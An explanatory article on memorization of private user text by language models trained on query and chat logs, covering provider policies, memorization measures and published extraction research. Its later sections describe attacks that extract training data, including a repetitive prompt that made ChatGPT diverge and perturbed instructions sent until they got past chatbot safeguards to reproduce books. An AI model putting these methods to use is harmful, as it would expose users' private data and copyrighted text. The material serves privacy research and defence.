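# Memorization and extraction of private queries from models trained on user logs

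## What do user logs contain, and how do models come to be trained on them?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its developers train it on text that people have written. Most of that text comes from the public web, but some comes from users of the developers' own services. Search engines, phone keyboards and chatbots record what people type, and developers value these logs because they show what people ask for. A model trained on user logs can store some of the wording and later reproduce it for a stranger. It can also reveal that a particular person's text was in the training data. Researchers have studied both kinds of leak since the late 2010s, often on models trained on web text, where outsiders can check a model's output against the original.

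### What a log holds

A query log is a service's record of what its users typed, usually with an account or device identifier and a time. An invented extract might look like this:

| User | Time | Query |
|---|---|---|
| 20817 | 3 March, 07:52 | weather |
| 20817 | 3 March, 07:58 | bus 14 harlow street timetable |
| 20817 | 3 March, 22:40 | sertraline while breastfeeding |
| 20817 | 4 March, 09:15 | marlow and pell carpets maternity tribunal |
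| 51133 | 4 March, 09:16 | weather |

An interaction log records whole exchanges, including the system's replies and any feedback. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her insurer has refused to pay for her son Daniel's epilepsy medicine, that she is two months behind with the rent, and that she needs an appeal letter by Friday. The log contains her message, the draft letter, her request for a firmer tone, the second draft and her thumbs-up for that draft.

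The second kind of log tends to be more revealing. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a 2025 Stanford study by King, Klyman and colleagues, points out that people give a chatbot context they would never put in a search box or a form. For example, someone who tells a chatbot they have HIV may also say how they caught it. People do this partly because detail improves the answer. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 5,928 real prompts containing sensitive statements from three public sets of chatbot conversations, and added 3,829 synthetic ones. Because they were looking for such prompts, the count doesn't show how common they are. They then took 384 prompts with exactly five sensitive statements each, deleted one statement at a time, and had a model score the chatbot's reply before and after. When the user wanted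 a task carried out, deleting social and family details lowered the score by 14.25 points, while deleting health details raised it by 0.19. The scores come from a model rather than from users, but they suggest that some disclosures improve the reply a lot and others don't improve it at all.

A few queries, such as "weather" or the name of a large website, also recur constantly, while a long tail of others were each typed once by one person. AOL, an American internet company, counted about 21 million queries in the log it released in 2006, of which about 10 million were distinct, an average of roughly two occurrences each. Since the most popular queries occurred many thousands of times, most of the distinct ones must have occurred only once or twice. Nobody can learn anything about user 20817 from "weather", but very few people could have typed the tribunal query, and user 20817 may well be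 the only one who also searched for the bus route.

AOL had meant the file for academic research. It covered three months of searches by about 650,000 people, with each account name replaced by a number. Within days, *New York Times* reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller had identified user 4417749. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a subdivision in the surrounding county, and for several people with the surname Arnold. These clues led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers, including those about her health and her dog. AOL had already withdrawn the file, but other people had copied it.

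Arnold could be identified because the account number linked hundreds of queries, some harmless and some less so, to one person, not because of any single query. A developer who trains a model on separate, shuffled queries removes that link and keeps only what each query reveals by itself. But a chatbot conversation may put a diagnosis, a town and an employer's name in one training example, and removing the account number doesn't separate them. King and colleagues cite a recent case of this kind, in which journalists identified at least one person from chat transcripts that contract workers had been reviewing for Meta.

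### How a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After training on enough text, it assigns most of the probability to words such as "right", "around" and "back". To produce a reply, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

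Training needs a measure of how wrong the guesses are, which is the loss. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a query probabilities of 0.01, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, in order. The negative natural logarithms are about 4.61, 1.61, 2.30 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, about 2.30. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss. Here it is 10, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. When a rare query has an oddly low perplexity, one possible explanation is that the model was trained on it.

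After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. Developers train in stages, starting with pre-training on a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and is called supervised when the dataset pairs prompts with replies for the model to imitate. In a later stage, developers train the model from feedback. Usually, people compare or rate replies, the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, and the chatbot's weights are then adjusted to favor replies that the second model scores highly. A thumbs-up in an interaction log can serve as such a rating.

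Chatbot companies reassure users by pointing out that only weights remain after training. An OpenAI article says that its models keep no copies of their training data, and Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that models "do not store text like a database". This is correct as a description of the file format, but it does not establish whether the weights can regenerate a particular sentence. The OpenAI article also says that the company removes duplicate content to reduce the risk of the model repeating training data.

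### The routes from log to model

The oldest and most direct way to use logs is to train a model to predict what users type. Search engines need such a model to complete half-typed queries, and keyboards need one to suggest the next word. The logs record what people have typed, so they serve as the training text, and every token of a user's text counts toward the loss. The finished model then offers likely continuations to anyone who types a few letters.

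Retrieval models, which choose the documents that answer a query, use logs differently. A common design turns the query and each document into a list of numbers. Training moves the query's list closer to that of the document the user clicked on and further from those of the other documents. The model returns a score or a list of numbers instead of text, so it cannot directly output an old query, but training on that query still affected its weights.

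User conversations reach chatbots through fine-tuning and feedback. Companies sometimes train a chatbot on conversations from a different service. The Korean company Scatter Lab, for example, used messages between couples to build its bot Lee Luda. Companies also combine query logs with interaction logs. In the FAQ for its older Copilot app, Microsoft says it trains its AI models on data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and Copilot itself, and that the search data is de-identified. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, a summary of King and colleagues' work, describes chats at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as routinely merged with search queries and purchases. The study's own claims are more cautious because they rest on privacy policies, which mostly set out what a company may do.

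When a developer fine-tunes on conversations, there is a choice to make about the loss. It can run over every token, so that the model learns to predict the user's words as well as the reply. Or the developer can mask the user's part:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σₜ mₜ

Here mₜ is 1 for tokens in the reply and 0 for tokens in the user's message. With this mask, the model still receives the message as context but isn't trained to predict it. Experiments on fine-tuned models indicate that masking the message affects how easily queries can be extracted. But a useful reply repeats details from the message, and the loss covers those tokens. The appeal letter in the example above, for instance, would name Daniel and his epilepsy. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft do not specify in their help pages on training which tokens the loss covers when they train on users' chats.

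### What the chatbot providers say in late 2026

King and colleagues read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025, and added a change that Anthropic announced that August. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is thin. Its written policies did not mention training on chats, and the researchers relied on a notice in the interface of its Nova chatbot, which said that Amazon may use people's interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their comparison table marks Amazon as "Not Specified". They are also inconsistent about Google, reporting in the text that they found no clear way to opt out but listing one in the table. Providers tend to exclude business customers' data from training unless those customers opt in.

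OpenAI still trains on chats from personal accounts, free or paid. One of its more recent pages, *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, describes the sharing as "enabled for you by default". Opting out protects only new conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, the company may still train on the entire conversation.

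According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the Keep Activity setting controls whether the company saves chats and trains generative models on them. Turning it off keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback, in which case Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats. The activity settings do not stop Google from processing chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

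Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to train on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the new arrangement as a choice. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to accept the terms and pick a setting, and after that could not keep using Claude without picking one. King and colleagues class the same change as a move to training by default. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which covers the version in force from July 2026, repeated that users control whether their conversations are used for training. In *Is my data used for model training?*, however, Anthropic reserves the right to train safety models on chats flagged for review, whatever the user chose.

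Microsoft has changed its policy the most since the Stanford study. It says that prompts, responses and file contents in the Copilot app it released on August 18, 2026 "aren't used to train foundation models", and that feedback isn't either. The older FAQ still applies to people who have not updated. Under that FAQ, Microsoft can train on their data unless they opt out, and it promises to remove names, phone numbers, addresses and similar identifiers first. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*, a consumer guide from late 2026, describes only the older policy.

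The November 2025 update to Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) and the March 2026 update to its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) both state that the company may train on messages that people choose to share with its AI features. In November 2025, the American fact-checking organization PolitiFact looked for a way for users of Meta's chatbot to opt out and found none.

How long a provider keeps the raw text is a separate question from whether it trains on that text. The retention periods in the table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and its 2025 announcement, Google's notice, Microsoft's older FAQ and, for Meta, the policy that King and colleagues read.

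| Provider | Saved chats | Training off, or temporary chat | Longer exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days | De-identified chats; security and legal duties |
| Google | 18 months unless the user changes it | 72 hours | Chats seen by human reviewers: up to 3 years, even after deletion |
| Anthropic | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | 30 days | Flagged chats: up to 2 years; feedback: 5 years |
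| Microsoft (older Copilot app) | 18 months by default | No separate period | None stated |
| Meta | As long as Meta needs them | No separate period | Legal duties |

Courts can override these retention periods. When a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, OpenAI told users that the order did not change their training settings.

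Deleting a chat removes it from the log but does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Anthropic says that if a user turns training off or deletes a chat, it leaves that text out of future training, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in models it has finished training.

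## What does it mean for a model to memorize a query?

Memorization means storing specific training text beyond what the model would predict from general patterns. Researchers can't look a query up in the model's weights, so they have to infer from its outputs whether the query is stored there. Most of the difficulty is in ruling out general patterns as the explanation. If a search engine's model completes "sertraline while" with "breastfeeding", it may only have learned that many people ask about medicines and breastfeeding. If it completes "marlow and pell carpets" with "maternity tribunal", general patterns are a much less likely explanation. Researchers have several ways of measuring the difference, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same text.

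### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the oldest of these measures in *The Secret Sharer*. They first gave a small demonstration, in which they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on this text to predict one character at a time. When they gave the model the sentence up to "078-", its most likely continuation was the rest of the number.

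A single success like this gives no scale, so they turned the idea into a test. The tester chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, draws the digits at random, and adds the sentence to the training data. This artificial secret is called a canary. After training, the tester ranks every possible sentence in that format by the probability the model gives it. The canary's exposure is

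exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of possible secrets. For nine digits |R| is a billion, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. A canary that ranks first has an exposure of 29.9 bits, the maximum, because log₂ 1 is 0. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0, or about 19.9. Someone who knows the format and tries candidates in the model's order would then hit the secret on the thousandth guess, where blind guessing would take about half a billion guesses on average. If the model has retained nothing, the canary's rank is random and its exposure is as likely to be below 1 as above it.

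In one run the canary was 281265017. It ranked first, and the runner-up differed from it by a single digit and was about 15 times less probable. But the canary starts with 2, and the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit after "The random number is". Choosing the most likely character at each step would therefore have missed the canary, while a search over whole sequences found it. A rank of 1 shows that the secret is in the weights, but an ordinary user might still never come across it.

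Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences as people write email and which Google trained on the emails of millions of users. The canaries were strings of five or seven random words, with the first two and last two treated as known. The researchers inserted them between 1 and 10,000 times into training on a billion sequences. Rare canaries had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10, which puts a canary in the top thousandth of the candidates. If three words were unknown and the vocabulary had 10,000 words, about a billion candidates would still rank ahead of it. Some of the researchers worked at Google, and the result covers only one model and one training procedure. Still, it is a rare published test of a product trained on private messages.

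The results on real secrets were worse. The emails of Enron, a bankrupt American energy company, became public during a federal investigation, and some contain social security and credit card numbers. The researchers trained a separate model on the emails of each person who had sent such a number. Their search fully recovered three of the ten secrets they examined: two credit card numbers and one social security number. The other seven had exposures between 10 and 36.

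Exposure depends on how many secrets are possible, so a secret with higher exposure can still take more guesses to find. One social security number had an exposure of 22 and one card number had 36. If the estimates are right, about 240 guesses would have been enough to find the social security number, compared with roughly 150,000 for the card number.

*The Secret Sharer* gives evidence that such leaks don't result from training a model for so long that it fits its training data at the expense of new text. Exposure rose while the model was still getting better at predicting new text, and peaked when that improvement stopped. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overlong training, didn't reduce exposure. Auditors now also use canaries to check differentially private training.

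### Completing a text from its own beginning

Canaries only work if the tester can add text before training. For a finished model whose training data is available, researchers use real passages instead. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) split a passage into a prefix and a continuation, give the model the prefix, and count the passage as memorized if the model reproduces the continuation exactly. They use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The continuation is 50 tokens long, about 25 words. Many chatbot messages are long enough for this test, but a typical search query is not. Researchers studying search queries therefore have to accept much shorter matches, which are easier to produce by chance.

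The tester in this experiment already has the text, and an attacker usually doesn't. A survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, therefore separates "discoverable" memorization, which the true prefix reveals, from "extractable" memorization, which someone can bring out with prompts written without access to the training data. (The 2022 paper calls the first kind extractable, so the word's meaning depends on the paper.)

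Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared how much training text models reproduce with and without its true prefix. They chose three models whose complete training data is public, so they could search it for every output. When they prompted with the first 50 tokens of training documents, between 0.14% and 0.52% of the outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. With ordinary sentences that did not occur in the training data, the figure was at most 0.03%. But with no prompt, or one common word, the models reproduced about as much training text as with the true prefixes, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Most of this text was duplicated licenses, code and templates. A person's rare query is unlikely to be reproduced that way, and a stranger is especially unlikely to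 know its prefix.

### Many attempts instead of one

Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeating a prompt can give a different answer, whereas greedy decoding gives the same one every time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates the probability q that the model produces the right continuation in one attempt. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A text counts as memorized, for a chosen n and p, if this chance is at least p.

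The greedy test can miss passages that random sampling would extract. In one of their examples, the model's first 36 greedy tokens matched the training text, but the correct next token was only the second most likely, so the greedy output diverged from the original. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage with probability 16.2%. A user would need about six attempts on average to extract it, and 14 for a 90% chance.

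Under the greedy test, a model with 2.8 billion parameters had memorized 1.3% of 10,000 Enron emails. With enough sampling attempts, the rate rose to 9.04%. The greedy figure can also overstate what a user could extract in a few attempts. If an email counts as memorized only when the chance of extracting it is at least 50%, the sampled rate approaches 1.3% only after about 17 attempts per email. The choice of test also changed which of two similar models looked safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling.

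The researcher has to decide what probability is high enough to matter. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) sets a minimum q for a passage to count as memorized. A low minimum makes sense for a card number, since an attacker can check each candidate elsewhere and needs only one success.

### Training with and without the text

Counterfactual memorization comes closest to the definition at the start of this section. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text x as

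mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the true text before each one. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of the other 300, so the researchers could score every document without training more models.

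A news item typed in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. An automatically written article about stock options scored 0.04, because the other models had trained on near-copies that changed little more than the company name and prices. In a query log, "weather" would score like the stock article, and the tribunal query would score more like the item in capitals. Extremely garbled text also scored low, because even models trained on it predicted it badly.

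The measures differ mostly in what they require and in what they overlook.

| Measure | What the tester needs | Sign of memorization | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A way to add canaries before training; the model's probabilities | The canary outranks equally plausible secrets | Leaks of real text unlike the canary |
| Completion from the true prefix | The training text | An exact continuation | Text that appears only after repeated sampling |
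| Extraction without the prefix | Prompts, and some way to confirm a match | A prompt brings out training text | Anything the chosen prompts fail to bring out |
| Probabilistic extraction | The training text; the model's probabilities | A high enough chance of success in n attempts | Leaks in different words, unless the tester allows inexact matches |
| Counterfactual memorization | Many models trained on different subsets | Accuracy falls when the text is left out | Secrets that other training documents repeat |

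Training hundreds of copies of a commercial chatbot is infeasible, so published rates for large models nearly always come from prefix tests. These tests check for exact wording, but a model can reveal information from a conversation without repeating its words. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added dialogues from invented characters to their models' training data because their first experiments had shown that even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed the characters' traits. A model could similarly associate Daniel's name with epilepsy without reproducing a sentence of his mother's message, and a test for exact text would not detect the leak.

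### Repetition, model size and prefix length

Carlini and colleagues (2022) ran the prefix test on four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 GB of text. They selected many repeated passages to measure the effect of repetition. In this sample, a model with ten times as many parameters reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The largest model completed 33% of them from a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% from a prefix of 450. Each doubling of the number of repetitions also increased memorization by about the same amount. The models rarely reproduced passages that were repeated only a few times.

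The percentages were much lower for typical training text. When the researchers drew passages at random and gave the models the first 950 of 1,000 tokens, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4%. The trends were also less consistent in other model families. T5 models, which learn to fill in missing words, completed far fewer passages, and they completed those repeated 138 to 158 times more often than those repeated 159 to 196 times. The first group was mostly blank space. Models in the OPT family, trained on a partly different and deduplicated dataset, showed the same trends but memorized much less, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the deduplication or the different data was responsible.

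Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that larger models memorize more. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) found that memorization roughly tripled between Pythia models of 70 million and 12 billion parameters. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found more memorization in models of 3 billion parameters than in models of 1 billion trained in the same way. *FictionalQA* (2025), reviewing earlier studies, calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in the field and adds that larger models can memorize after fewer repetitions.

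In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues inserted chosen texts between 0 and 256 times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They assigned the number of copies at random, which let them separate the effect of repetition from that of wording that is easy to predict. This is hard to do in studies of existing models. The same number of copies led to more memorization in the smaller training set, so a raw count means little without the amount of other text. They also found that models can forget text that appears only early in training. *Hubble* tested only pre-training, but if both results carry over to fine-tuning, models fine-tuned on user conversations may be especially likely to memorize them, because the fine-tuning dataset is small and is used last.

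*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) also found that longer prefixes reveal more memorized text. It tested three chatbot-style models trained to follow instructions, using prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens surrounded by other text, as in a real conversation. The added text lowered the total because borderline passages no longer appeared, but many passages appeared regardless, and a few appeared only with the added text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* found that models recalled repeated book excerpts far better near the beginning than at places chosen throughout. People who use autocomplete type a query from its first word, so they may be supplying the most effective prefix, though tests on book excerpts don't establish this for queries.

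### How a low average can hide a complete leak

A memorization rate averages over many texts, but the harm falls on the few people whose text the model reveals. Suppose a tester inserts 1,000 nine-digit canaries, each belonging to a different imaginary user. The average exposure will be about 1.44 if the model memorizes none of them, and about 1.47 if it memorizes one perfectly and none of the others. The tester would probably dismiss the difference as noise, even though one user's number would be fully recoverable.

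Rates have the same problem at the scale of a real log. If a model trained on AOL's roughly 10 million distinct queries could reproduce 0.01% of them, it could reproduce 1,000 queries, but a random sample of 50,000 queries from the log would include only about five of those. Chance would determine whether those five were website names or medical searches. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend measuring sensitive text separately. The Enron test did this, and three of its ten secrets were extracted in full.

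### True-looking secrets that the model did not memorize

A model that has learned what phone numbers look like will produce phone numbers. If a region has assigned 2 million of its 10 million possible seven-digit numbers, a random number has a one-in-five chance of belonging to somebody. A match with a real number is therefore not by itself evidence of a leak, though the number's owner may reasonably suspect one.

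Researchers estimate how often a model succeeds by guessing by testing it on text it did not train on. In the 2022 study, GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages from the Pile, although it had trained on a different collection of web text. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on the Pile, completed 40%. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Both collections come from the internet and may share some passages, so 6% probably slightly overestimates the rate of pure guessing. Hayes and colleagues used emails from another source as their comparison. They counted an email as reproduced if the model had at least a 90% chance of generating it within 500,000 attempts. By that measure, the model reproduced 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the others.

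A model may also infer the answer from hints in the prompt. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that such hints inflate estimates of memorization. For example, if a prefix contains someone's full name and their employer's web address, many models could work out the person's email address without having memorized it.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on Enron emails. Some fragments were very probable after fine-tuning but had already been fairly probable before it. Others became many times more probable but were still unlikely ever to appear. Extraction depends on the final probability, which matters to a user whose secret could be shown to a stranger. The increase is better evidence that the model learned something from the emails, so an investigator needs it to decide whether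 a log was the source of a leak.

Even the claim that a text was absent from training can be ambiguous. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) examines definitions that count a text as training data if it shares a long enough run of tokens with the dataset, and finds that models can complete texts that these definitions exclude. Suppose a developer removes the tribunal query from a log before training but leaves in a misspelled version that user 20817 also typed. The model might then produce the correctly spelled version, which an exact search of the training data would not find.

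## How is training text extracted from a language model?

An outsider who can't run the prefix test has to get a model to produce memorized text without knowing what that text is. The outsider then has to distinguish it from text the model made up, which has proved harder.

### Generating samples and ranking them

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, worked out the basic method on GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenAI had trained it on 40 GB of web pages and published the model but not the dataset. The attack required only black-box access to the model, including its output probabilities, and did not target any particular person or document.

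The researchers first generated many text samples from the model. When they gave it no starting text, it often repeated the same popular passages, and several hundred of 200,000 samples were copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. They used two methods to get more variety. One flattened the model's probabilities at the start of each sample, which made unusual openings more likely, then restored them over the first 20 tokens so that the model could continue a memorized passage once it had begun one. The other started each sample with 5 to 10 tokens from other web pages.

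They then ranked the samples by signs of memorization. Low perplexity is the obvious sign, but it works badly alone, because GPT-2 also gave low perplexity to one phrase repeated over and over and to the numbers from 1 to 100. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was. One such measure came from a smaller GPT-2, used as a reference model. Another came from zlib, a file compression program that shrinks repetitive text very well:

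score = log(perplexity) / size in bits after compression

Dividing the logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity on a sample by the sample's zlib-compressed size in bits gives a score that helps identify memorized text. Suppose two samples both have a perplexity of 3, whose logarithm is about 1.10. A repeated phrase that compresses to 400 bits scores 0.00275, while a list of contact details that compresses to 4,000 bits scores 0.000275. The list is more likely to be memorized, because GPT-2 predicts it easily even though it contains little repetition.

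The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, which gave them 18 ranked lists. They took 100 samples from near the top of each list, 1,800 in all, and searched the web for matching text. OpenAI then checked the samples against the training data, confirming 604 distinct memorized passages, about a third of the total. The best combination was prompting the model with the openings of web pages and ranking the output with zlib, where 67 of the 100 samples were memorized. When the model was given no prompt and its output was ranked by perplexity alone, 9 were.

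Most of the passages were news, log files, licenses and similar text. Outside the news text, 46 passages named individuals. Another 32 passages contained contact details, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The model had memorized some passages that occurred in only one training document. All of this information was already public, and the researchers had chosen GPT-2 partly for that reason.

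The 604 passages made up about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, whereas prefix tests on other models suggested that they memorized roughly 1% of theirs. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) investigated this gap by running the same kind of attack on nine models with public training data, so that a program could check every output against that data. They generated a billion tokens from each model and counted exact copies of at least 50 tokens. These copies made up 0.16% to 1.44% of the output, and each model yielded hundreds of thousands or millions of distinct 50-token sequences. The earlier attack had extracted far more training text than anyone could verify by hand. On the largest GPT-Neo model, after several hundred billion tokens of output, the attack recovered about 35% of the passages that the true prefix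 was known to reveal, plus others that the prefix test had missed.

### Why chatbots seemed to have memorized so little

ChatGPT seemed unusually resistant to the standard attack. When Nasr and colleagues tried a version of it on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens were in copied passages. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

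The difference likely has two causes, neither of which removes anything from the weights. A chatbot's software inserts a marker after the user's message to open the assistant's turn, so the model starts a reply instead of continuing the user's text. Training from feedback also teaches chatbots to decline some requests, which can include requests for training text.

Researchers found that a certain repetitive request eventually made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and produce text that resembled web pages. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Their blog post, *Extracting training data from ChatGPT* (2023), reports that copied passages made up more than 5% of the output in the most productive configuration.

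OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers merged four public collections of mostly web text into a 9 TB dataset and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length by comparing recent news articles with older training data. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, but the dataset contained only 70.

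They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained some that matched the dataset. They defined personal information broadly, including web addresses and social media handles, and put the number of people affected in the dozens. Still, when an output appeared to contain personal information, the information was real 85.8% of the time.

To test how well chat training had hidden this text, the researchers gave gpt-3.5-turbo the beginnings of 1,000 of the longest passages they had extracted from it. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while the instruct model completed 75%. An auditor who ran only this prefix test on the chatbot would have missed nearly all of these passages. The result also suggests that the passages came from pre-training, since OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the two models on different data.

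The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and published it 90 days later. The attack did not work on the other production models they tried. They note in the blog post that a company can easily block one kind of request, but the memorized text stays in the model and a different kind of request may still extract it.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, the later version of the work, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported recovering thousands of training examples from commercial models with two attacks that undo chat training. A. Feder Cooper, who worked on both versions, writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026) that for one attack, the team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to weaken ChatGPT's chat training. They then extracted pieces of *New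 York Times* articles from this altered copy of the model, not the one the public was using. The articles came from OpenAI's earlier training, not from the examples the researchers had supplied.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

More recent work has recovered much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text at once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they had to send many randomly altered versions of the instruction until one got past the safeguards.

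Their matching rule was strict. A program found the runs of words that the output and the book had in common, in the same order. It joined runs separated by one or two words and discarded anything shorter than 20 words. It then joined runs separated by up to ten words and discarded anything shorter than 100. The score was

recall = matched words in the remaining passages / words in the whole book

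If a model reproduces one 2,000-word passage and fifty scattered 15-word sentences from an 80,000-word book, only the long passage counts, so the score is 2.5%. The table gives the best single run for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Altered instructions needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
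| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against treating these figures as a ranking. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. Most attempts on the thirteen books they tried, eleven of them in copyright, recovered 10% or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright. When the researchers tried again in December 2025, three months after notifying the companies, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced the four tested, and these results don't show how they would respond.

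The experiment shows that safeguards on a commercial chatbot can fail to stop the model from reproducing text it has memorized very well. It provides much less evidence about text that occurs only once in the training data. The researchers mostly chose books that another model had memorized heavily, according to an earlier study, and a best-selling novel probably recurs in web data many times, in full or in quotations, unlike a user's letter to an insurer.

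### Text that a model almost reproduces

A model can also miss an exact match by a single token. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), measure how close the model came. They take the last n tokens of a training passage, s₁, …, sₙ, and give the model the true text before each one. Then they count the tokens that the model did not rank first:

k = number of positions t where sₜ ≠ the model's most probable token, given the prefix and s₁, …, sₜ₋₁

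If k is 0, greedy decoding reproduces the whole ending. In tests on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, this happened for 10.5% of passages with ten-token endings. Another 18.7% needed one or two corrections.

Their attack tries to make those corrections during generation. At each step it considers the target model's 20 most probable tokens and compares each one's probability with the probability from a small reference model:

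score = 2 · p(target) / (1.5 · p(reference) + 0.5)

Suppose the next word in a training conversation is "Daniel". The target model gives "the" a probability of 0.45 and "Daniel" 0.35, while the reference model gives them 0.60 and 0.02. Greedy decoding would choose "the", but the attack chooses "Daniel" because it scores about 1.32, compared with about 0.64 for "the". The target model's probability for "Daniel" is unusually high for a model that had learned only general patterns. Using this method, Chen and Shokri recovered some endings with one or two wrong tokens in a single attempt, after greedy decoding had failed on all of them.

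The paper overstates its result by describing the remaining 89.5% of passages as partially memorized. That group includes every passage with k between 1 and 10, even those where the model ranked two or fewer of the ten tokens correctly. General patterns alone could explain a few correct tokens. The passages with small k are stronger evidence of memorization, though ten tokens is short enough that some could still be lucky guesses.

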